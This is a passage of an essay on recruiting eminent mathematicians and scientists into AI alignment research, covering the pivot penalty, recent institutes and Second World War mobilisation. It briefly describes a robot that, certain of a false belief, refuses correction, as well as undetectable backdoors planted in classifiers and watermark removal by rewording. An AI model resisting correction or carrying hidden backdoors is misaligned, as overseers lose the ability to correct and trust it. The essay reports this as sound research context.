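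The famous cases also don't show what would have happened if these scientists had stayed in their original fields. Franklin and the chemist Linus Pauling were both working on DNA, so someone else would probably have found the structure within a few years without Crick. His counterfactual impact was large, but much smaller than the importance of the discovery suggests.

### Less to learn, but slower feedback

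Alignment is a young field with few settled methods, which should make it easier to enter. Hill and colleagues found that after large pivots, researchers tend to write papers that combine knowledge in new ways but have little grounding in familiar combinations. Such grounding usually helps a paper succeed. Alignment has few familiar combinations, so newcomers should have less to catch up on.

However, in the young fields where newcomers did well, they could also find out quickly when they were wrong. Delbrück's viruses could burst a bacterium in about half an hour, and he could count the results the next day. Quantum theorists could check their equations against precise measurements of the light that atoms emit.

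In some alignment research, newcomers can check their work quickly. They can test a method for detecting deception on an existing model within days, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof. But nobody can yet test whether a method will still work on a system far more capable than people. A recruit who works on that question could spend years on a bad idea without finding out, and few experienced colleagues could confidently tell them it was bad. The penalty for changing field is therefore likely to be below average for recruits who run experiments on current models or prove precise theorems, and above average for those who try to solve the whole problem.

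### How much to discount a recruit's record

The table gives a rough estimate of the discount by applying three slopes from Hill and colleagues to a researcher who starts at a pivot size of 0.5. At that size, the 2010 line gives a 5.6% chance of a high-impact paper.

| Basis for the estimate | Typical change of broad field (0.5 to 0.7) | Complete change of journals (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers compared with each other | 24% lower | 61% lower |
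| Each researcher compared with themselves | 13% lower | 34% lower |
| Researchers pushed by a retraction | 68% lower | Too far to extrapolate |

Hill and colleagues' own figure of 40% for a typical change of field is higher than the 24% in the first row because they used more recent papers, for which the penalty is steeper. Their 40% is a reasonable figure to plan with. The comparisons within careers suggest a smaller penalty, but moving from pure mathematics to alignment is a bigger change than usual, and the retraction results suggest that the true penalty could be much higher. The evidence does not rule out anything between about 15% and 70%.

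This discount applies to each paper, and a recruit will also write fewer papers while learning the field. If she wrote half as many as usual in her first year, a 40% discount on each would mean she produced 30% as much important work as usual.

Each of Colbourn's fellows has to be worth five good researchers. The top 1% of physicists receive about seven times the average number of citations. If changing field reduced their output by 40%, each would be worth about four average researchers already in the new field, or about two if the reduction were 70%. Even a funder who could identify the top 1% perfectly would therefore lose money on a one-year contract, unless the recruits were much more than seven times as good as the average researcher.

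The average loss is considerably smaller for recruits who stay longer. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so after three years in alignment, new papers on it would no longer count as a large pivot. If the penalty also ends after three years, a recruit who stays for ten years loses 40% in each of the first three and nothing after that, an average of 12% a year. The same physicist would then be worth about six average researchers a year.

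## What happened when eminent researchers moved into AI safety

The evidence for the pivot penalty comes from millions of papers on every subject. Only a handful of eminent researchers have moved into AI safety, several of them in 2026, but their cases are much closer to the choice an alignment funder faces. Before these moves, alignment organisations tried recruiting through workshops, private offers, prizes and grants, and mostly attracted people early in their careers.

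### Workshops, offers, prizes and grants

From 2012, MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops where they spent about a week on problems in logic and probability. A workshop in April 2013 produced the theorem about FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove the other program will cooperate. John Baez, a well-known mathematical physicist, attended a workshop that December, wrote about it on his blog and went back to his own subjects. The workshops did bring MIRI some staff. Nate Soares, then an engineer at Google, attended one at about the same time as Baez, joined MIRI the next year and was running it by 2015.

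Private offers seem to have done no better. A participant in the 2022 argument about MIRI's hiring reported that people had offered more than $500,000 a year to a few leading researchers, mostly in machine learning and computer science. Those at universities often refused, because companies had been making them similar offers for years. Some people reacted badly, perhaps because the offers felt like bribes. The participant named nobody and thought some mathematicians might respond differently.

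In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief could fool them by putting a photograph of it in front of the lens. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report whether the diamond is there, rather than what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC's staff judged each entry by trying to describe a case in which the method would fail. If they could not do so easily, the entry won a prize.

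ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No entry solved the problem. The contest attracted students rather than famous professors. One of the biggest winners was Sam Marks, a doctoral student in number theory who later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The contest partly answers the worry that nobody can judge alignment work, since looking for a counterexample took ARC hours rather than years. But ARC could only judge ideas this way because it had already spent months working out what a failure would look like.

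In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That December the team announced $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million for outside researchers, along with $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, before most of the funded work could have appeared. A professor who had changed direction because of a Superalignment grant would have lost the people meant to use the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of AGI were "being increasingly marginalized" at the company.

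### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Aaronson is the best test so far of Colbourn's proposal. He was a leading theorist of quantum computing with a chair at the University of Texas, and he had said he would need a well-posed problem. OpenAI invited him anyway, and in June 2022 he took a year's leave to study what the theory of computation could contribute to AI safety. He wrote at the time that he didn't know the answer, and he ended up staying for two years.

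By November he had a result, a way to mark text so that its origin could be proved later. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one at random. (Strictly, it picks *tokens*, which can be parts of words.) Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. For each candidate word *i*, with probability *p*ᵢ, a secret key and the preceding few words determine a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The model then chooses the word with the largest value of

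*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

If the *r*ᵢ behave like random numbers, the model still picks each word with exactly its original probability, so text quality does not suffer. (The quantity −ln *r*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ follows an exponential distribution with rate *p*ᵢ, and word *i* has the smallest value with probability *p*ᵢ.) But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. For example, if two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the larger *r*, which averages 2/3 instead of 1/2.

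Anyone with the key can detect this by adding up ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over all the words. Ordinary text scores 1 per word on average. Marked text averages 1.5 per word if every word was chosen from two equally likely options. After 100 such words, ordinary text should score about 100, with an SD of 10, and marked text about 150, so confusing the two would be very unlikely. The method fails when each next word is nearly certain, as when the model recites a famous speech.

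Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, but OpenAI did not release it while Aaronson was there. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a survey by the company, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it marked their text and a rival did not. OpenAI also pointed out that people could remove the mark by having another AI system reword the text, a weakness Aaronson had described himself. It added that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Two months later, Google DeepMind published a related method in *Nature* and reported that its Gemini chatbot was already using it.

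Aaronson, an eminent newcomer, found a problem and solved it elegantly within six months, but his employer shelved the solution. His counterfactual impact was probably modest, because a group at the University of Maryland published a different watermark only two months after he described his. Watermarking is also not closely related to alignment, since it helps people catch cheats and propagandists but would not make a system pursue what its developers intend.

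According to Aaronson's later account, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to ask him for the mathematical definition of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it, then go back to telling him about watermarking. This suggests a lack of direction. Aaronson made progress almost at once when he had a precise question, but neither he nor Sutskever could turn the central problem into one. He returned to Texas in 2024 and has continued to work on alignment theory, so his leave at OpenAI affected his research even after it ended.

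### Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio

Russell and Bengio already worked on AI, so they had much less to learn. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, moved into safety without being recruited, because he became worried about what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

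His group's best-known idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. In the "off-switch game", a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that she judges it wrongly 1% of the time. The robot's expected results are:

| Robot's choice | Robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot is 99.9% sure |
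|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 9.98 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 5.9 | 9.89 |

In Russell's framework, a robot that is unsure what a person wants benefits from letting her switch it off, but one that is nearly certain does better to ignore her. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if a programming error makes the robot certain of something false, it has no reason to let anyone correct it, even though this is exactly when people would need the switch. The framework explains why uncertainty helps, but engineers still have to make sure the robot is uncertain.

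CHAI's students may turn out to matter more than its theoretical results. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on the off-switch game, now runs a research group at MIT. Adam Gleave co-founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, and Rohin Shah went to lead safety research at DeepMind. Unlike a visiting fellow, a professor who changes direction within his own field can bring a laboratory and a stream of doctoral students with him.

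Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He turned to AI safety in early 2023, after ChatGPT led him to think that machines as capable as people might arrive much sooner than he had expected. He went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors.

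LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could guard another AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if that probability is too high. One obvious weakness is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio, still thinks the fear of losing control of AI is misplaced.

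Both men have had more influence on policy than Aaronson. They sat on the expert planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier version of the research agenda that divides safety work into several imperfect layers. That influence depends on fame within AI, so a topologist recruited into safety work could not bring it.

### Jacob Tsimerman's two posts

Tsimerman, one of the four Fields Medal winners in July 2026, said after the ceremony that he was starting a job at OpenAI. According to Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, he took leave from the University of Toronto and wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI systems.

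In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published just before the OpenAI announcement, reports that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students and had already shifted his research towards safety. He most likes being the first to solve a hard problem, and he doubted that he would enjoy mathematics once machines always solved the problems first.

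Money does not seem to have been decisive for Jacob Tsimerman. He had worked for two trading firms as a graduate student, and he chose mathematics because the projects were longer and freer. He told the Toronto Star that he joined a company because the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026). But we can't tell how he would have responded to a smaller offer, or to a larger one from a nonprofit.

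Tsimerman is more likely than most prizewinners to choose problems well. His doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, supplied his early problems, and Tsimerman later set out to prove that he could find his own. He looked for areas where methods he already knew would be useful but nobody had tried them. With two colleagues, he used this approach to prove a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. But this was all in mathematics, where he could tell whether a proof worked.

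Others were less impressed by Tsimerman's move. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on machine learning, compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The German magazine Spektrum reported harsh criticism of his decision to leave mathematical research. A mathematician who knows him warned in an online discussion against treating him as representative of the profession, because he likes trying new things and might get bored with AI safety in a couple of years. Tsimerman has called the departure temporary, and told the podcast TOE that he was grieving over it.

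In September he announced a second position, as co-founder and scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with engineers and researchers at the frontier of AI. The first full semester begins in January 2027. MAISI received US$10 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026).

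Be Giant describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company, so it is separate from OpenAI. MAISI's director appears to have kept his OpenAI job, since Hemmadi mentions both posts and neither outlet reports a resignation. The director most likely holds both while on leave from Toronto, but neither outlet explains how he will divide his time. Holding both posts helps MAISI because its director will know OpenAI's models from the inside, but visitors may wonder whether the institute would publish a result that embarrassed his employer.

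MAISI is the closest anyone has come to Colbourn's retreat and sabbatical, and it costs far less. Its $10 million would pay two of his fellows for a year. If a semester cost $150,000 per professor, the same money would cover 66 professor-semesters, enough to fill slightly more than two semesters. Be Giant reports that the institute will run seminars and working groups, like a university department, and will publish through lecture notes and blogs when journals are too slow. Tsimerman loves to be first, but he says the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped".

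One weakness of the format is that a professor who spends four months learning about alignment may go home to teach just as she is becoming useful. Researchers produce less when they are new to a field, and scientists with short grants for a new topic tend to drift back to their old one. MAISI's success will therefore depend on what its visitors do afterwards. If AI overtakes mathematicians by the summer of 2028, as Tsimerman forecasts, the institute has about 18 months from its first semester before skill at proving theorems stops being scarce. The ability to decide which theorems would make a system safer might stay scarce for longer. Tsimerman's talk for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, begins with the question of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

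### Cryptographers start an institute

Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai think their field has already answered a similar question. In August 2026 they founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on cryptography, Vaikuntanathan is known for methods of computing on encrypted data, and Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute. Kalai decided that the best place to work on safety was outside a company within weeks of Tsimerman deciding the opposite.

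They take encryption as their model. For centuries people invented ciphers, others broke them and the inventors patched them. In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security, usually explained as a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted version of one of them and has to guess which. A method is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The definition ruled out methods that people had trusted. If anyone can encrypt a message, and the same message always gives the same result, the attacker can encrypt both messages herself and compare the results with the one she was given. A secure method therefore has to use randomness, which few people would have guessed beforehand.

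RESI aims to produce definitions of that quality for AI, designs that satisfy them, and proofs of what no design can achieve. It also aims to find out whether guarantees survive when people combine several safe parts into a larger system. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan had already contributed an impossibility result before founding RESI. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they and two colleagues showed that a company hired to train a classifier could hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key could then change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing the classifier's behaviour would reveal the backdoor to the buyer.

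Of the outsiders, RESI's founders changed subject the least. Cryptographers are used to assuming that a system is trying to cheat, so the founders can keep using methods they know. It is less clear whether the analogy holds. Users of encryption mostly agreed that they wanted their messages kept secret, and the definition made that wish exact. People agree much less about what they want from a superintelligent system, and it is harder to state an attacker's limits when the attacker is also the system one is trying to design. RESI replies that progress does not depend on a single breakthrough and that partial definitions can improve current systems along the way. At its launch, it had not chosen its working groups or their leaders.

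### Why more mathematicians are looking for something else to do

MAISI and RESI opened in a year when AI was disrupting mathematicians' careers. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing questions.

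*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), found that nearly 70% of young mathematicians were less inclined to stay in academia. Its respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, and almost all answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. If anything, they have probably become more pessimistic since. However, they don't have permanent jobs, and hiring managers in AI safety say they already have plenty of talented junior people.

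Senior mathematicians have been slower to leave, and some have declined to work for AI companies on the companies' terms. When OpenAI approached several about an external advisory board, they and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, called AGMAI. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company. Their first task was to help OpenAI decide how to release its mathematical results, which has little to do with alignment. But the group shows that some of the most eminent mathematicians will give time to a problem created by AI when they care about it and can stay independent.

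Universities and foundations are also competing for the same people, mostly by helping them remain mathematicians. The Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help the profession adapt to AI, 1.5 times the size of MAISI's first grant. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends training and money for students and early-career researchers. Its sixth recommendation includes AI safety as one purpose of partnerships between universities, companies and governments.

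Researchers were interested in working on safety before they had a way into the field. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme in late 2025, started from the observation that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin. MATS has since launched a residency for researchers with their own ambitious agenda. It lasts 6 to 24 months, which is long enough to get through the hardest part of changing fields.

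Lionel Levine is trying to supply the agenda with a collection of open problems. It began as a survey article. While he was writing it, the AI systems Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of problems, which he organised into eight research programmes and put online. The same systems can now solve many such problems, so the people he attracts may be most useful for discarding questions that don't matter.

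### Objections from people already in the field

The LessWrong discussion in which Levine announced his collection also contains the best case against it. One participant, who had spent years on the mathematical approach, thought MIRI had been wrong to tell people that alignment was a mathematics problem rather than a programming problem. This participant had come to see it as mostly conceptual, and thought progress would require people to live with unresolved questions for years and stay willing to revise even their basic assumptions. Few newcomers seem inclined to do this, however able they are, and showing them where to look has not helped. Another participant asked whether turning alignment into neat puzzles had ever won over anyone who would otherwise have walked away, or produced clearly useful work, and nobody offered an example.

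RESI's founders would probably agree that the concepts have to come first, but they believe that finding the right definition is a skill people have shown in other fields and can use again. Yudkowsky doubts that this skill carries over. The two views lead to different predictions about RESI's first few years, so RESI is a useful test of them, provided that somebody outside the institute judges its definitions.

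The mathematician who started the discussion was more worried about the senior colleagues leaving for OpenAI, and wanted them to hear the basic arguments about extinction before they accepted. Recruiting them for alignment would have been a bonus. Patient conversation had persuaded about 20 friends and colleagues that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. But this depended on personal trust, and doing the same with 200 acquaintances looked laborious and much less likely to succeed.

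Another participant suggested that mathematicians might find this hard to take in because working on a problem in mathematics almost never makes it worse, whereas in AI it can. A mathematician who joins a company to make its models reason better may do more harm than a colleague's safety work does good. As a hypothetical example, if ten mathematicians went into alignment and 100 into capabilities research, and each of the 100 did a tenth as much harm as each of the ten did good, the net benefit would be zero.

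Some people join knowing the risks. In September Christiano said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team because he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Tsimerman publicly welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to pause or slow AI development. But a recruit's good intentions don't determine what the employer does with the work, as Aaronson found with his watermark.

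### What the cases support, and what would count as success

All seven people who moved, from Aaronson to RESI's three founders, had already thought about the risks of AI or worked on its safety. All except Aaronson founded or co-founded a centre, and Tsimerman did so within weeks of taking a job. None is known to have moved for anything like Colbourn's $5 million. These cases are good evidence that eminent people can be interested in alignment, which some people doubted in 2022. They provide almost no evidence about whether money would persuade someone who isn't interested, because nobody has published the result of such an offer.

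We know which eminent researchers moved into AI safety, but not how many declined. If OpenAI and the new institutes approached ten eminent mathematicians for each one who joined, recruiting will soon get harder, because the most willing have already joined. If they approached only two for each one who joined, there may be many more to recruit. MAISI could help answer this by publishing how many professors it invited and how many accepted.

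It is too early to judge the research. Tsimerman has been at it for about four months, in which time even Delbrück and Crick had nothing to show in biology. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, was still making the case for the approach on 30 November. Papers, famous visitors and even hard theorems would be weak signs of success, especially now that AI systems can supply the theorems. Better ones would be:

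- a developer changes how it trains or releases a model because of a result, as Google did with watermarking
- a proof that some approach cannot work persuades the people pursuing it to stop
- a theory correctly predicts how a new model will misbehave before anybody has tested it
- alignment researchers with no connection to the institute build on its definitions
- two years after their semester at MAISI, more of the visitors are working on alignment than of the applicants it narrowly turned down.

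The first of these could happen within a year. The third would be the most convincing, because a model's behaviour can disprove a theory even when experts disagree about whether the theory is any good.

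## How governments recruited elite scientists in the Second World War

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, 78% of its top physicists and 52% of its top chemists had taken part in government war research (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). The government had begun organising that research only 16 months earlier. AI safety has so far attracted a handful of similarly eminent people.

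The American effort began in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to work on military problems. That summer the committee surveyed universities and listed their researchers and facilities. In 1941 it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD gave most scientists contracts to work at their own universities, but gathered others in central laboratories for some of the largest problems.

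### Who asked whom

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, developed radar. In the autumn of 1940, British visitors brought the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of short radio waves, to the United States, and OSRD's predecessor needed physicists who could build radar sets around it. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, agreed to find them. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) describes how Lawrence approached other accelerator builders he knew. Lee DuBridge, who led the cyclotron project at Rochester, became director. MIT happened to be hosting a nuclear physics conference that autumn, and recruiters signed up the core staff before it ended, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Work started on 10 November, months before MIT had a final contract.

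The Rad Lab's name suggested nuclear physics in order to mislead outsiders, and some junior recruits knew very little about the job. Louis Moose, an engineer interviewed for ETHW's *Oral-History*, had never heard of radar. He was likely to be drafted, and his draft board had offered him a job designing electrical conduits for a battleship, but he thought the Rad Lab "sounded much more intriguing".

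J. Robert Oppenheimer personally did much of the recruiting for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He spent the first three months of 1943 crossing the country to see people, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Most of the physicists he wanted were already doing war work, so he had to persuade their project leaders to let them go. A group at Princeton came easily because Lawrence had just cancelled its project. Its leader, Robert Wilson, called it "a research team without a problem". The University of Illinois did not release Donald Kerst, whose new X-ray machine could photograph explosions, until August.

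Britain's codebreaking agency, based at Bletchley Park, recruited through personal connections. In *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'*, Christopher Smith (2018) describes how its head, Alastair Denniston, asked university contacts, some of them codebreakers from the First World War, to suggest suitable people. From 1938 the agency ran short training courses for academics, who then recruited others. The mathematician Gordon Welchman brought in several of his own Cambridge students. Recruiters could not describe the work, so they hinted at it over a glass of sherry and expected candidates to understand.

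| | Rad Lab | Los Alamos | British codebreaking agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early size | About 20 scientists, November 1940 | About 20 research scientists, March 1943 | About 200 staff, September 1939 |
| Later size | Nearly 4,000 people in 1945 | Far above the 100 or so scientists first planned | Over 10,000 people, December 1944 |
| Average time to double | About 8 months | About 9 months | About 11 months |

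The British figures include stations outside Bletchley. In the London Review of Books' *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*, the logician Robin Gandy says Bletchley itself grew from about 100 people to about 7,000, which gives the same doubling time.

### Pay without a raise

According to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account, co-written by a former laboratory administrator, Los Alamos set scientists' pay by one of two rules. One was a scale based on degrees and the years since earning them. The other, "no loss no gain", kept people at their previous rate of pay. Because universities normally paid for ten months a year, the laboratory multiplied academic salaries by 12/10. A professor who had earned $4,000 for ten months would get $4,800 for twelve, or $400 a month in both jobs.

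The laboratory had no approved system of raises or promotions until February 1944, and even the new policy did not provide for raises beyond a salary of $400 a month. That salary, $4,800 a year, is about $80,000 in 2022 dollars at the rate Gross and Sampat use to convert OSRD's budget. This is close to a MATS fellow's stipend and about a sixtieth of what Colbourn wanted to offer.

Scientists cared about pay once they arrived. Hawkins and colleagues call salary policy the personnel department's "greatest single difficulty". Men from industry earned more than men from universities, and technicians often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

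But money doesn't seem to be why the scientists came. Security rules allowed recruiters to tell scientists something about the project, but not technicians or office staff. Hawkins and colleagues report that technical and administrative staff were the hardest to find, and that the isolation and restrictions were very hard on them. Scientists largely accepted the same conditions because the work interested them and they understood its importance. The comparison is imperfect, since technicians were also in great demand elsewhere, but it suggests that explaining the purpose helped.

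Companies were more concerned with their own gain. Gross and Sampat note that several refused research contracts until the government let them keep the patents on their inventions.

### Those who refused or left

Isidor Rabi, one of the Rad Lab's leaders, would not move to Los Alamos but agreed to visit as a consultant. He thought radar mattered more for winning the war, and he disliked the idea of a bomb as the culmination of three centuries of physics.

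Rabi and Robert Bacher, another Rad Lab physicist, also objected to a plan to commission the scientists as army officers. In *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, an article in the Sciencemadness library, Bacher recalls that they were "horrified". They warned Oppenheimer that military control would cause friction and damage morale. In February 1943 the army agreed to keep the laboratory civilian until at least January 1944. Bacher joined, but submitted a resignation to take effect if the army took over, which it never did. The mathematicians who agreed to advise OpenAI only through an independent group set a similar condition. Eminent recruits may bargain harder over who controls their work than over pay.

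Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, was invited in 1943 to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. She refused, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb, although she had fled Nazi Germany and understood the threat.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building one. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They had friends there and an unfinished problem, and the war with Japan continued. Mathematicians who join an AI company to work on safety could find it just as hard to leave if their work shifts towards capabilities.

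### What OSRD spent and what lasted

OSRD's annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. In total, it spent $536 million on research and development, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It chose contractors for speed and quality, favouring those that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. As a result, ten states received about 90% of the money.

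The contracts stated a general objective and left the method to the scientists, who often started work weeks or months before signing. Many contracts ran for only about six months, but both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Short contracts like Colbourn's might work better with a similar understanding.

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) examine what happened after OSRD closed. They collected records of all 2,254 contracts, held by 461 contractors, and matched the resulting inventions to US patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. The Massachusetts county that includes MIT and Harvard produced about one in seven of the patents from OSRD's work.

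Gross and Sampat then compared clusters, each consisting of one kind of technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Clusters with higher and lower shares had grown at similar rates before 1940 but diverged afterwards. Relative to its pre-war level, a cluster with twice the share had about 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. New companies had moved in or started up, and inventors were building on each other's work. The growth did not depend on continued government funding, and follow-up work by the original inventors did not explain it.

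Some of this growth may have displaced growth elsewhere, since inventors and companies can move. Still, the effect lasted for decades, whereas scientists who won NIH grants for new topics drifted back to their old ones within about five years. The effect may have lasted because OSRD put many people in the same place, because companies could sell what came out of the research, such as better electronics, or both. A large alignment institute could also bring people together, but its theorems might have few buyers.

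### How far the scientists had to move

The Rad Lab is an example of how quickly able people can take up a new subject. Most of its early recruits were nuclear physicists. By January 1941, two months after work started, they were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the army asked them for experimental sets for its planes.

Some codebreakers moved even further from their original fields. Denniston thought mathematicians were probably the most suitable, but he considered several classicists to be among his ablest staff. The British Academy (2015) lists people who worked in wartime intelligence and were, or later became, humanities scholars. The historian Harry Hinsley, who analysed naval intelligence at Bletchley, compared the job to working out the meaning of a Latin text and thought it required close attention to detail more than experience at sea.

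But many of the celebrated moves were to work close to what the scientists already did. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* notes that the nuclear physicists at the Rad Lab already knew high-frequency electronics from building accelerators. The first groups at Los Alamos had been studying the fast neutrons that set off a nuclear explosion, so their workplace changed more than their subject. Several of Bletchley's senior codebreakers had been breaking codes since the First World War, and many of the students there had not yet established themselves in a field.

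The wartime laboratories are also weaker evidence for the importance of a few brilliant people than people often assume. Smith notes that historians now credit much of Bletchley's success to good management and an almost industrial system for handling messages. About three quarters of the agency's staff were women, and few of them had the famous codebreaking jobs.

A topologist who takes up alignment is more like the classicist than the accelerator builder. However, the classicist could learn from people who had been breaking codes for twenty years.

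### Which wartime conditions hold for alignment

The wartime laboratories benefited from an agreed threat, defined goals, relevant existing science, state power over scientists' careers, trusted scientific leaders and clear tests of success.

The United States drafted more than 10 million men, so the war threatened friends or relatives of nearly every American scientist. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about the threat from AI, as Bengio and LeCun do. Recruitment does not require universal agreement, since most leading American physicists joined the war effort while their country was still at peace, though they could already see what Germany had done to France.

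Alignment has no single goal as definite as building a bomb. In a 2026 appeal to fellow mathematicians, the blogger alkjash compares AI safety to the war effort but calls it a "sprawling network of interconnected problems". OSRD also worked on dozens of problems, from submarine detection to malaria, but an officer could say what each device or drug had to do. Nobody can yet specify a trustworthy superintelligent system in that way, although RESI's founders hope to.

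Wartime scientists could also build on much existing theory. When Los Alamos opened, the physicist Robert Serber calculated that a bomb would need about 15 kilograms of uranium-235 or 5 of plutonium, and both figures proved roughly right. Where the science was missing, talent and money were sometimes not enough. OSRD organised a programme to make synthetic penicillin, and some scientists promised results within months, but the programme did not succeed during the war. Companies instead learned to produce enough natural penicillin from mould. Alignment theorists have nothing as reliable as Serber's estimates, so their position may be closer to that of the penicillin chemists.

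The US government had power over careers that no alignment funder has. Senior scientists could choose their jobs, but the average scientific or technical employee at Los Alamos was under thirty and could be drafted. From February 1944 the War Department refused to exempt men under 22 working for it or its contractors. The army drafted the laboratory's youngest scientists and sent them straight back to work there as soldiers. Federal wage controls also limited what rival employers could pay, which must have made "no loss no gain" easier to maintain. Alignment organisations have to compete with AI companies that face no such limits and can offer a researcher such as Deitke $250 million.

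Alignment most resembles the wartime effort in having respected scientists who can recruit their peers. Tsimerman can invite mathematicians much as Lawrence invited accelerator builders, and Goldwasser and Bengio have similar standing in their fields. But the wartime effort also had Bush, who had direct access to the president and an almost unlimited budget. He could settle disputes over which laboratory should do what, while the leaders of today's institutes can only try to persuade each other.

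Clear tests may have mattered most. In the summer of 1944, measurements at Los Alamos showed that reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that would set off the planned plutonium bomb too early. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which worked in a test less than a year later. An alignment laboratory that chose an equally mistaken design might not find out until somebody had used it to build a superintelligent system.

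## How more capable people could be created, and how long it would take

People who favour creating enhanced researchers want them to be more capable than any scientist Bush or Oppenheimer could recruit, and they discuss four methods. Parents could choose among embryos by their genes. A laboratory could repeat that choice over several generations before any child is born. Scientists could edit many genes at once, or they could enhance adults. Companies already sell the first method, but nobody has shown that any of the others can greatly raise human intelligence.

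### Choosing among embryos

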